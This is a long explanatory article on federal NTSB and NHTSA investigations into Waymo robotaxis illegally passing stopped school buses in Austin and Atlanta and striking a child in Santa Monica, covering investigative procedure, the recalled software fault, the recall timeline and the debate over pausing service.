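# The NTSB's Preliminary Findings on Waymo's School Bus and Pedestrian Incidents

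## What the NTSB released in March 2026, and how robotaxis are investigated

On 3 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings on two incidents involving driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operated both cars.

On 12 January in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing, and sent a remote human helper a question about whether the bus had active signals. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 23 January in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a 9-year-old girl who had hurried into the road between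 two stopped vehicles near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries and needed no ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Neither document gives a cause. The NTSB marks both as preliminary and subject to change, and in its *Media Resources* it tells journalists not to use the facts in a preliminary report to speculate about the cause. In the Austin case, a human helper's wrong answer may turn out to be a large part of the explanation, but the preliminary findings don't explain why the helper got it wrong or why the car needed help with a bus it had already stopped for.

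### How the NTSB works

The public knows the NTSB mostly for investigating air crashes. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, as Airways explains, so that it could examine a transport system whose regulators might be part of the problem. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on what caused an accident and what should change. The agency investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, but under the statute in GovInfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, it investigates only the highway accidents that "the Board selects".

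The NTSB starts a case by gathering facts and issues a preliminary report roughly a month after the accident. The Waymo findings took a little longer, coming 50 days after the Austin incident and 39 days after the collision. Investigators later write longer factual reports and place them in the public docket, the open file of evidence. The staff then analyse the facts and draft a final report with a "probable cause", the agency's formal conclusion about why the event happened. Safety recommendations usually come with it. The NTSB gives 12 to 24 months as its general target in *The Investigative Process*, which would put the final Waymo reports between January 2027 and January 2028. If a report takes more than two years, the agency has to explain the delay to two committees of Congress.

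The NTSB's best-known investigation of an automated car took twenty months from the crash to a vote on its cause. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel as a backup. The NTSB published an early report that May (Streetsblog California, 2019). In November 2019 it opened the docket, which held more than 400 pages of documents. They described serious safety lapses but did not assign a cause, Fortune (2019) reported. Two weeks later, the Board voted 3-0 on the cause.

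The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of its operators, the victim's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB chairman, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not put safety first. The final Austin report may likewise cite factors beyond the remote helper's role.

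Waymo takes part in both of the current investigations under the NTSB's party system. The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it brings in organisations that have technical knowledge it lacks. The other party is Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), whose bus was involved, in the Texas case and the Santa Monica police in the California case. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, a party may send technical specialists but not lawyers. It checks the factual reports for accuracy and may submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public docket, but it has no part in the analysis or in writing the report. A party that withholds information can lose its party status, under a federal rule that CustomsMobile reprints.

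Waymo can correct facts and argue publicly for a conclusion, but it can't help write the NTSB's conclusions. The NTSB still depends on Waymo for much of the evidence, because the company owns the car's cameras and logs. The threat of losing party status only partly addresses this dependence.

The NTSB can't fine a company, take a car off the road or order a software change. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that its recommendations are not binding and that many of those on automated vehicles have gone without a satisfactory response. In the Tempe case, for example, the NTSB recommended that the federal car safety regulator require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that the regulator set up a process for evaluating the assessments.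 By 2021, according to a list Koopman cites, the NTSB had rated the response to both recommendations unacceptable.

Koopman thinks the recommendations are worth having anyway, because they record what the industry should be doing and who has declined to do it. That seems right, though this kind of pressure works slowly.

### Why investigate when nobody was badly hurt?

The NTSB announced its Austin investigation on 23 January, the same day as the Santa Monica collision, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported the response of Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who said that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human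 drivers. The NTSB is a small agency, but it has reason to spend a year or two on these incidents, partly because they kept happening. Austin ISD had counted about two dozen by that January, and federal law lists "problems of a recurring character" among the grounds on which the Board may investigate an accident. The same software also drives every car in the fleet, so a mistake that does no harm on one street can recur on another where a child is crossing. Koopman adds that if Waymo found and fixed the fault in private, no other company would learn from it. He thinks the purpose of the investigation is to teach the whole industry, not to help Waymo debug its cars.

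### NHTSA and the recall route

Those Tempe recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a regulator within the Department of Transportation. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can compel a manufacturer to fix a vehicle. Its investigations are also narrower. NHTSA looks for a vehicle defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whereas the NTSB may examine anything that contributed to an event, including NHTSA's conduct.

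A defect investigation normally opens with a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA tries to finish within eight months. If the concern remains, the agency can move to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 18 months. During this stage, its staff test components, inspect vehicles and send the manufacturer formal requests for information. The next steps are a letter requesting a recall, an initial decision that a defect exists, a public meeting and finally a recall order. The manufacturer can end the process early by starting a recall itself. It must file a public report in either case, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.

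NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses on 17 October 2025, prompted by media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall that December, and the remedy was a software update.

If NHTSA doubts that a recall's remedy worked or that it covered enough vehicles, it can investigate the recall itself by opening a recall query. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened one for 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the company said the fix was in place. NHTSA aims to complete recall queries within eight months too, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, so an answer might come in the summer of 2027.

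Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate preliminary evaluation five days later. The NTSB and NHTSA are therefore investigating both incidents in parallel. Federal law gives the NTSB's work priority but leaves NHTSA's own powers intact. The two agencies must exchange information, but no other agency may take part in the NTSB's decision on probable cause.

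### What a driverless car has to do

Waymo describes the fifth-generation system in both cars as Level 4 on a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving, but only within set areas and conditions. Nobody has to be ready to take over, and if something fails, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to step in.

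A Level 4 car can still send a question to a person elsewhere, who replies with information or advice but does not steer. The industry calls this remote assistance, and the helper in the Austin incident was providing it.

Engineers divide driving into perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a delivery van that has stopped in the bike lane. Perception means using the sensors to identify the cyclist and the van, and to work out where each is and how fast it is moving. Prediction means estimating what will happen next, in this case that the cyclist will probably swing into the car's lane to get round the van. Planning means choosing a path and speed in response, most likely slowing down to let the cyclist go first. In software, an early mistake tends to affect the later steps. For example, a system that mistakes the cyclist for a lamp post will predict that it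 won't move.

Something like that happened in Tempe. Uber's car combined radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was traveling at 45 mph and was still roughly 350 feet away. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, it was too late for ordinary braking, and Uber's engineers had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator.

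The question the Waymo car sent in Austin was whether the school bus's signals were active, which is a matter of perception. But a system that detects the signals correctly must also apply a rule that holds for almost nothing else on the road. Koopman notes that a stop sign on the side of a bus means something quite different from one on a post, and he would expect a system that learns the whole driving task from data to have trouble with rare cases like this. He raises this as something for the industry to consider, not as a diagnosis of Waymo's cars.

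### When a driver must stop for a school bus

In the United States, a school bus stopping for children turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Drivers in both directions must stop because the children may be about to cross the road.

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* governs the Austin incidents. A driver approaching a stopped school bus from either direction must stop before reaching it if its visual signal is on. The driver may not proceed until the bus starts moving again, the bus driver waves traffic through, or the signal is turned off. Either the lights or the sign alone counts as a signal, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *DPS Highlights School Bus Safety Efforts* (2017).

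As an exception for divided roads, a driver need not stop for a bus on the other side of a physical barrier or a strip where vehicles may not drive. The Texas statute adds that a left-turn lane alone does not count as a divider. The Waymo car that passed the bus on 12 January was coming the other way on a street where only a left-turn lane separated the two directions, so it still had to stop.

Other states have different rules. New York requires drivers to stop even when the bus is on the far side of a divided highway. California lets oncoming traffic continue if the road has two or more lanes in each direction, so an oncoming car on a California street laid out like the one in Austin could legally have passed the bus. A company that runs robotaxis in several states has to make sure its cars follow each state's rule.

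A first offence in Texas carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000, and a court can suspend a repeat offender's driving licence for up to six months. Licence suspension is a poor fit for robotaxis because they have no driver. Koopman argues that a person who had broken the school bus rule dozens of times would probably be off the road by now, while Waymo had faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He suggests a points system for automated vehicles that would make a company stop operating in the conditions where its vehicles repeatedly commit dangerous violations.

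The Texas rule requires a vehicle to stop for a school bus and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had trouble largely with staying stopped. According to NHTSA, the defect behind the December recall could lead a car to slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

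## Autumn 2025: the first violations and the software recall

### The Atlanta incident

On the afternoon of 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let children off. Its red lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were out. The crossing control arm is a bar that swings forward from the front bumper and makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. A driverless Waymo car came up to the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped.

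According to NHTSA, the car then steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and turned further left to go down the road past the bus's entire left side. It passed the crossing arm, close to the children getting off, and then the stop arm. A woman filmed the incident, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* recounts. The local station WXIA-TV aired video of the car that month, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

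Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The Autopian quotes a similar explanation, in which Waymo blamed the angle of approach, and asks whether the car had recognised that the vehicle was a school bus.

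The car's view of the stop arm was plausibly blocked when it arrived, since the arm is on the far side of the bus. That does less to explain why the car then drove across the front of the bus, through the strip of road where children cross, and passed the stop arm at close range. School buses have flashing red lights on the front as well as the back.

### The federal investigation and the Austin videos

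NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October based on this single incident. The agency estimated that about 2,000 cars ran the same system. Waymo's fleet was driving around two million miles a week and had passed 100 million miles in July, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin ISD to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers hadn't reported anything, said Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of its police force. But the district had put stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016, and by late October the cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 12 times. On 29 October the district's lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and to fix the problem, NewsNation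 reported. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates".

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reported that the total had risen to 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five of them had come after Waymo's reassurance. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo kept them running.

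In one of the November videos, a Waymo car on South First Street stops while a student crosses in front of it, then accelerates before the student is out of the road. Waymo said that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". The student had already cleared the car's lane, so that may be literally true here, but drivers have to stay stopped because a child might turn back or another might follow.

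On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo twelve numbered demands, with answers due by 20 January 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers every instance from the previous three years in which Waymo knew of an allegation that one of its cars had passed a school bus that was loading or unloading. It also counts cases in which the bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. For each one, NHTSA wanted:

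- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- video of any remote assistance
- a reconstruction showing the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users

The reconstructions matter most for determining the cause, because NHTSA's engineers could use them to check Waymo's explanation against what the car calculated at the time.

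In the letter, NHTSA first asked how Waymo keeps its cars safe around stopped school buses, including what criteria the software or a remote helper uses to decide that a car may pass one. This was 40 days before a remote helper in Austin gave the wrong answer about a stopped bus. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure outsiders would need to calculate a violation rate. Waymo had to list every relevant design change since March 2020 and any it might make in the next 120 days, and give its own assessment of the causes. An incomplete or late answer could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

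### How the fault worked

Waymo gave its public explanation a week later, in the recall filing that appears as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These features are sensible, because a robotaxi stopped on a narrow street should move if an oncoming city bus can't get past.

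The feature activated wrongly around school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus that had its signals on, the system calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The system responds by moving the car when it is in the way, so the car drove on.

Waymo says that these features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a version dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. It changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and as a result the system sometimes determined during a school bus stop that the car was obstructing somebody. Waymo doesn't say which predictions went wrong. The new method may have more often predicted that a waiting bus was about to pull away, which would make a car standing near it look like an obstacle.

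On this account, the car perceived the bus well enough to stop for it, but its prediction was wrong, and the planning software acted on that prediction.

A bad prediction alone should not have made the car move, though. Waymo says the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on, so before November the software could prioritize getting out of the way. If it had done so for as long as the features themselves had existed, which the filing suggests but doesn't quite establish, the August release exposed an existing weakness. In that case, a change to the prediction software could have made the car start breaking a rule it had previously followed, even if engineers had changed nothing related to school buses.

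In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects to the underlying logic. A school bus doesn't move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a waiting car doesn't delay it. He is right, so the old ranking would be hard to defend even if every prediction had been accurate.

Some outside experts suspect Waymo had made a much larger change. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks the company has been moving towards end-to-end learning, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, with less reliance on separate modules and explicit safety rules. She said in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) that the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Koopman raises the same possibility but calls it speculation.

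The filing lends this some support, since it traces the fault to a software change that disturbed an existing ability. But it mentions only a new prediction method. The system also sounds at least partly modular, since engineers can identify a particular feature for not impeding buses and lower its priority. Waymo says publicly that it combines the two approaches.

### From the first event to the recall

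Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found the event through its own field monitoring and received no citation. It connected the event with the fault only later.

In October, Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. They identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo tested the hotfix and then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December a second body, the Safety Board, decided to conduct a recall.

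The filing is dated 10 December, although a copy of the federal listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), lists the report as received on 8 December. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Waymo therefore filed the recall about three weeks after it had finished the repair. Waymo owns all of these cars, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify. It had already updated every car, so the filing did not change how they drove.

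The recall put Waymo's formal report of a safety defect on the public record, along with the software versions that contained it and a description of what the remedy was supposed to do. NHTSA could then check the remedy against that description, as it set out to do with the recall query of November 2026.

Koopman asks why there was no recall for the first fix, and the filing contains part of the answer. When the Field Safety Committee approved the hotfix, it also began to study the behaviour's comparative risk, and the Safety Board later looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Waymo seems to have decided separately whether to change the software and whether to declare a safety defect, and the second decision took a month longer.

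Waymo has also acted before issuing a recall in other cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) noted that by December 2024 Waymo had updated software that had let its cars hit chains and gates, and that it recalled the software in May 2025. In a 2026 recall over construction zones, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving before the Safety Board decided on the recall (NHTSA, 2026).

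NHTSA had also been questioning Waymo. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defect investigations office, asked whether the company had stopped running cars at the times Austin ISD had specified and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025). If it did, she asked, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?" The Safety Board made its decision eight days later. The timing suggests that her question influenced the decision, though Waymo had begun comparing the risks before the email arrived and might have reached the same decision anyway.

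Two days after the board decided on a recall, Waymo issued a statement that left open whether there would be one, according to a Reuters report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Waymo announced the recall late on Friday 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Peña, the chief safety officer, called the recall voluntary and said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo said at the same time that it believed the November update was sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service around schools.

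### Does the fault explain the incidents?

The Atlanta incident started the federal investigation, so it is an obvious case for testing Waymo's explanation. It happened on 22 September, the date Waymo gives for the first known event, so it is natural to assume they are the same event.

The details of the event in the filing and the Atlanta case don't match very well. The car in the filing slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA says the Atlanta car initially stopped. Waymo found the event in the filing through internal monitoring, whereas the public learned of the Atlanta case from a bystander's video. The filing doesn't name a city or mention driving around the front of a bus or children getting off.

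The citations don't settle whether Waymo's event and the Atlanta one are the same. Waymo's event drew none. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations by December, and the city's police told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they had sent Waymo six notices, which include a $1,000 fine. *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses in Atlanta*, from the small local outlet Spotlight South Cobb News, seems to count the case under federal investigation among those six. If that's right, the Atlanta car did receive a penalty, and the two events are probably different. But Atlanta police mail these notices to Waymo and distinguish them from ordinary traffic tickets, so Waymo may not have counted them as citations.

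The incident in Waymo's recall report and the one that led NHTSA to investigate appear to be separate events, though their shared date is a reason to doubt it. The report either omits the incident that prompted the investigation or, if there was only one event, describes it without its most dangerous part.

The Atlanta case also only partly fits the fault. The car stopped and then drove on while the stop arm was out, which matches. But by Waymo's own account the bus was blocking the car, and the car entered the bus's path only when it drove across the front. It's hard to see how that manoeuvre would get the car out of the bus's way, although the filing allows that the system may have reacted to some other priority vehicle.

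Waymo's September explanation also points to a different kind of failure from the one in the recall report. If the lights and stop sign were hidden, the car had a perception problem. The recall report describes a decision problem, in which the car yields to the bus and then proceeds when it should keep waiting. Both could have occurred in the fleet, and even in Atlanta, but fixing the decision problem would not fix the perception problem.

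The Austin school district's 19 videos run from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The faulty software version is dated 20 August, and Waymo didn't deploy it broadly until mid-September. If a Waymo car did pass a bus illegally on 19 August, it was running older software.

The range ends on the date of an actual violation, which makes it more likely that its start, "the first day of school," is also the date of one, though the phrase may only describe when the district began counting. NewsNation also reports that the violations began in the first week of school. A violation later that week could in principle have involved one of the first cars to receive the new version, but Waymo's own first known event came a month later.

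In Atlanta, too, the violations may have begun before the faulty software version existed. The school district counts its six violations from May 2025, about three months before that version, and Education Week (2026) gives the same starting month for a later total of nine. A count that followed the school year would start in August, so May may well be the month of the first case.

Waymo said its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that the earlier rate wasn't zero.

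Not all of the cars behaved as the filing describes. NewsNation reported that some of the Austin videos show a Waymo car passing the bus's first stop arm, halting abruptly alongside, and then passing the second. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for Austin ISD, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some cars did not stop at all before approaching the bus. Koopman thinks Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". He says that in many of them the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, and that when one does stop and then go, it usually isn't moving aside to make room for the bus.

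Koopman is a harsh critic of the company, and a video can't show what the software was calculating. If the software determined that the car was obstructing a bus, the car might drive straight on instead of moving aside. The cars that never slowed are a bigger problem for Waymo's account, because the defect described in the filing applies only to cars that were "stopped or stopping".

The fault appears to account for only some of the violations. By 14 November, cameras in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 illegal passes, while Waymo attributed 12 citations across its whole fleet to the fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of that city's 19 violations and all six in Atlanta would remain unattributed. Some of the gap may come from notices that Waymo hadn't yet received or matched to an event.

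The November update also contained "other enhancements" to how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, so the company appears to have known there was more to improve than the priority rule. The filing doesn't describe these enhancements.

Austin ISD cited the five violations that followed Waymo's letter of 5 November as proof that the updates weren't working. The evidence is weaker than that, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo only began installing the hotfix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, three days after the last of the five violations. The letter's reassurance was premature, but the fix had not yet had a fair test. After 17 November every car had the update, so Waymo could no longer blame the old software for later violations.

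## November 2025 to January 2026: violations continue after the fix

### How Austin ISD counts violations

Once every Waymo car had the November update, Austin ISD was unusually well placed to check whether it worked. According to School Transportation News, all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras from BusPatrol, a camera enforcement company. The district brought in BusPatrol in 2024, apparently to replace or upgrade the cameras it had installed in 2016.

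When the system detects a possible violation, it sends the footage to BusPatrol, whose staff discard anything that doesn't look like an offence under Texas law. District police review the rest and mail a citation to the car's registered owner, which is Waymo in these cases. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief, described the process in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

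At least two people have therefore looked at each clip before it is counted, which should make outright false alarms rare. Some cases may still be less clear. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that he had looked into the Austin cases and that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in all of them.

At about $300 per violation, the fines might change how a commuter drives, but they are trivial for Waymo. Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, a news aggregator's summary, says that Waymo had paid about $7,200 by January, when the count stood at 24 violations. The fine per violation is below the minimum under state law, probably because the district issues these citations under a city ordinance.

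### From 19 violations to 24

The district counted 19 violations in its letter of 20 November. News outlets give conflicting accounts of five of them. Insurance Journal (2026) says they occurred after Waymo's software updates, which would mean the finished fix had already failed. Axios says they occurred after Waymo *said* it had made updates.

The letter supports Axios, since Austin ISD counts the five violations from 5 November, the date of Waymo's reassurance, when the company had only begun installing the update. The delay in reviewing footage may have added to the confusion. On 20 November, the district told Waymo that since the 18th it had learned of three more violations, but all three had happened by the 14th.

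The first known Austin violation after the finished update came on 1 December. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* put the number of Austin violations at 20 as of that day. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said students were boarding and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it.

Waymo decided on the recall the next day. In NHTSA's copy of the filing that followed, Waymo doesn't link any citation after 14 November to the fault, although the district had by then shown it the 1 December video. Waymo either hadn't finished analysing that incident or thought it had a different cause. If the cause was different, the update could have fixed the fault described in the filing without stopping cars from passing school buses.

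FOX 7 Austin reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The 13 December date is doubtful because it was a Saturday, and Particle gives 12 December instead. Particle also describes a December clip in which a Waymo car slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross.

On 14 January the district put the total at 24, though other figures from that month are slightly lower. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reported that the local television station KXAN had found 22 recordings, with children visible in seven. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) still gave 23 on 29 January.

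The dated violations add up to 24, so 23 was probably the total before 12 January. The NTSB also mentions an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, which would bring the total to 25 if the district's police confirmed it as a violation.

Five of the 24 violations happened after Waymo finished the update. Unlike the five in the district's letter, these are good evidence that the fix was inadequate.

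Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. It is unclear from the Austin figures whether that was true. The district had counted 1.5 violations a week in the autumn. There were five in the eight weeks after the update, but schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so the rate was roughly one per school week. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting more buses.

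### The request to pause

In a letter on 20 November, the district had asked Waymo to confirm by the end of that day that it would stop operating its automated vehicles during school bus hours. The request had no geographical limit, although news reports often describe it as a request to stay away from schools. The two daily periods add up to eight hours and ten minutes and cover both rush hours.

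Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told The Verge that a pause was "not a heavy lift" because it would last only about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon. Her estimate greatly understates the pause the district wanted, though it may be fair for the streets around a single school.

Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating", Sneed said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When Reuters asked Waymo in early December why it had refused, the company's statement did not include a reason, according to the copy in the AI Incident Database.

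Waymo's other statements give some idea of its reasons. It told KXAN, whose report NewsNation carried, that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. It told FOX Business that its cars now did better than human drivers, and in January it said they had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human benchmarks. It had also asked to meet the district's leaders in person on the day they demanded the pause.

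The 1 December violation weakened the first of these reasons. The update may still have helped, but the district had asked for a pause until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and the violation showed that Waymo couldn't.

### When should a company stand down?

Safety engineer Phil Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when there is documented proof that its software breaks traffic laws, and whether people outside the company should have a say. NHTSA had raised part of this question with Waymo on 3 December, when it demanded documents on the processes that can lead the company to ground its fleet or restrict where it operates.

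An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. A company might include city streets but exclude blizzards. Koopman thinks Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses early in the series of violations. Its cars would then have had to avoid them where possible and come to a safe stop if they met one.

Waymo could do this without taking every car off the road for eight hours a day. Koopman suggests that it could route its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the relevant times, since school districts publish the schedules, or use the bus-tracking app that Austin ISD has had since 2016. The cars could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, regardless of its lights. Waymo could also put human safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses.

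A reader who replied to Koopman's newsletter supported the NTSB investigation but objected to how he framed the debate. The reader asked whether it would be a worthwhile trade if automated cars led to far fewer deaths and injuries overall but were less safe in a few rare situations, and pointed out that most human drivers commit several moving violations a day.

Koopman argues that a good overall record doesn't excuse the school bus violations. A human driver couldn't contest a ticket for illegally passing a school bus by saying they had done it dozens of times without hitting a child. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in the same situation.

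Koopman applies his standard to clear-cut situations that a reasonable human driver would handle well, such as a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. Applying it to everything a car might encounter could keep a much safer vehicle off the road for being slightly worse at something rare.

The reader's argument counts against the full pause that Austin ISD requested. If Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, replacing their trips with human-driven ones for eight hours a day could get somebody hurt. The argument is much weaker against rerouting cars around bus stops, which would keep nearly all of them in service. Waymo could have refused the pause and still rerouted its cars, but Koopman says that, as far as anyone outside the company knows, it didn't reroute them.

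Relying on Waymo's overall record is also a problem because, as Koopman notes, Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles on earlier software. The recalled fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so a long safety record on older versions could not have revealed it.

### How can outsiders tell whether a fix works?

Koopman also asks why anyone should believe a company the next time it says a problem is fixed. He says Waymo had already failed twice, with the November update and then with the December recall. That counts the same fix twice, since the recall's remedy was the November update. But Waymo formally presented that update as the remedy after a car running it had already passed a school bus.

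He suggests that Waymo should have to prove to school districts that it has solved the problem, and that districts would be justified in wanting to witness the testing. A few successful stops wouldn't prove much, though. A common rule of thumb is that if a system completes *n* independent trials without failing, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

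Waymo says its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, so it might have been able to gather that much evidence within a week or two of the update, if it could reliably detect its own violations. Outsiders could see the failures that Austin's cameras caught, but they didn't know how many times the cars had stopped correctly.

### Two cars and seven buses in a parking lot

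Austin ISD kept asking for a pause but also tried to help. In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, offered Waymo the use of district buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh said his staff did everything Waymo's people asked.

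The session probably took place around mid-December. Hafezizadeh said that "another two or three violations" followed it, which fits the incidents of 19 December, 12 January and perhaps 14 January. If the session had taken place before 11 December, at least four violations would have followed it.

Waymo described the work as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". At a Senate hearing in early February, Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, again said the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns, The Verge reported. He also said Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already added some further fixes to its software.

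The recalled fault was a wrong decision to move after the car had already yielded to the bus. Data on light patterns would help a car recognise whether a bus's signals are on, but it would do little to correct that fault. The session's focus on lights therefore suggests that Waymo's engineers suspected a perception problem as well, though Waymo may just have been gathering useful data while it had the chance.

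Flashing lights are hard for software to read because each lamp is dark for part of its cycle, so a single camera image can show an active signal that looks switched off. The software has to combine images over time, for buses whose lamps differ in shape, brightness and flash pattern. A stop arm can also be edge-on to the car or hidden behind another vehicle. Using buses from several manufacturers would help Waymo sample some of this variety, but an open parking lot has none of the traffic or children found at a real stop.

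The signals also override what a driver would otherwise do, as a police officer's directions do. NewsNation reported that Austin police had seen Waymo's cars drive around officers and ignore their directions when the traffic light was green. Waymo said it had made progress in understanding gestures.

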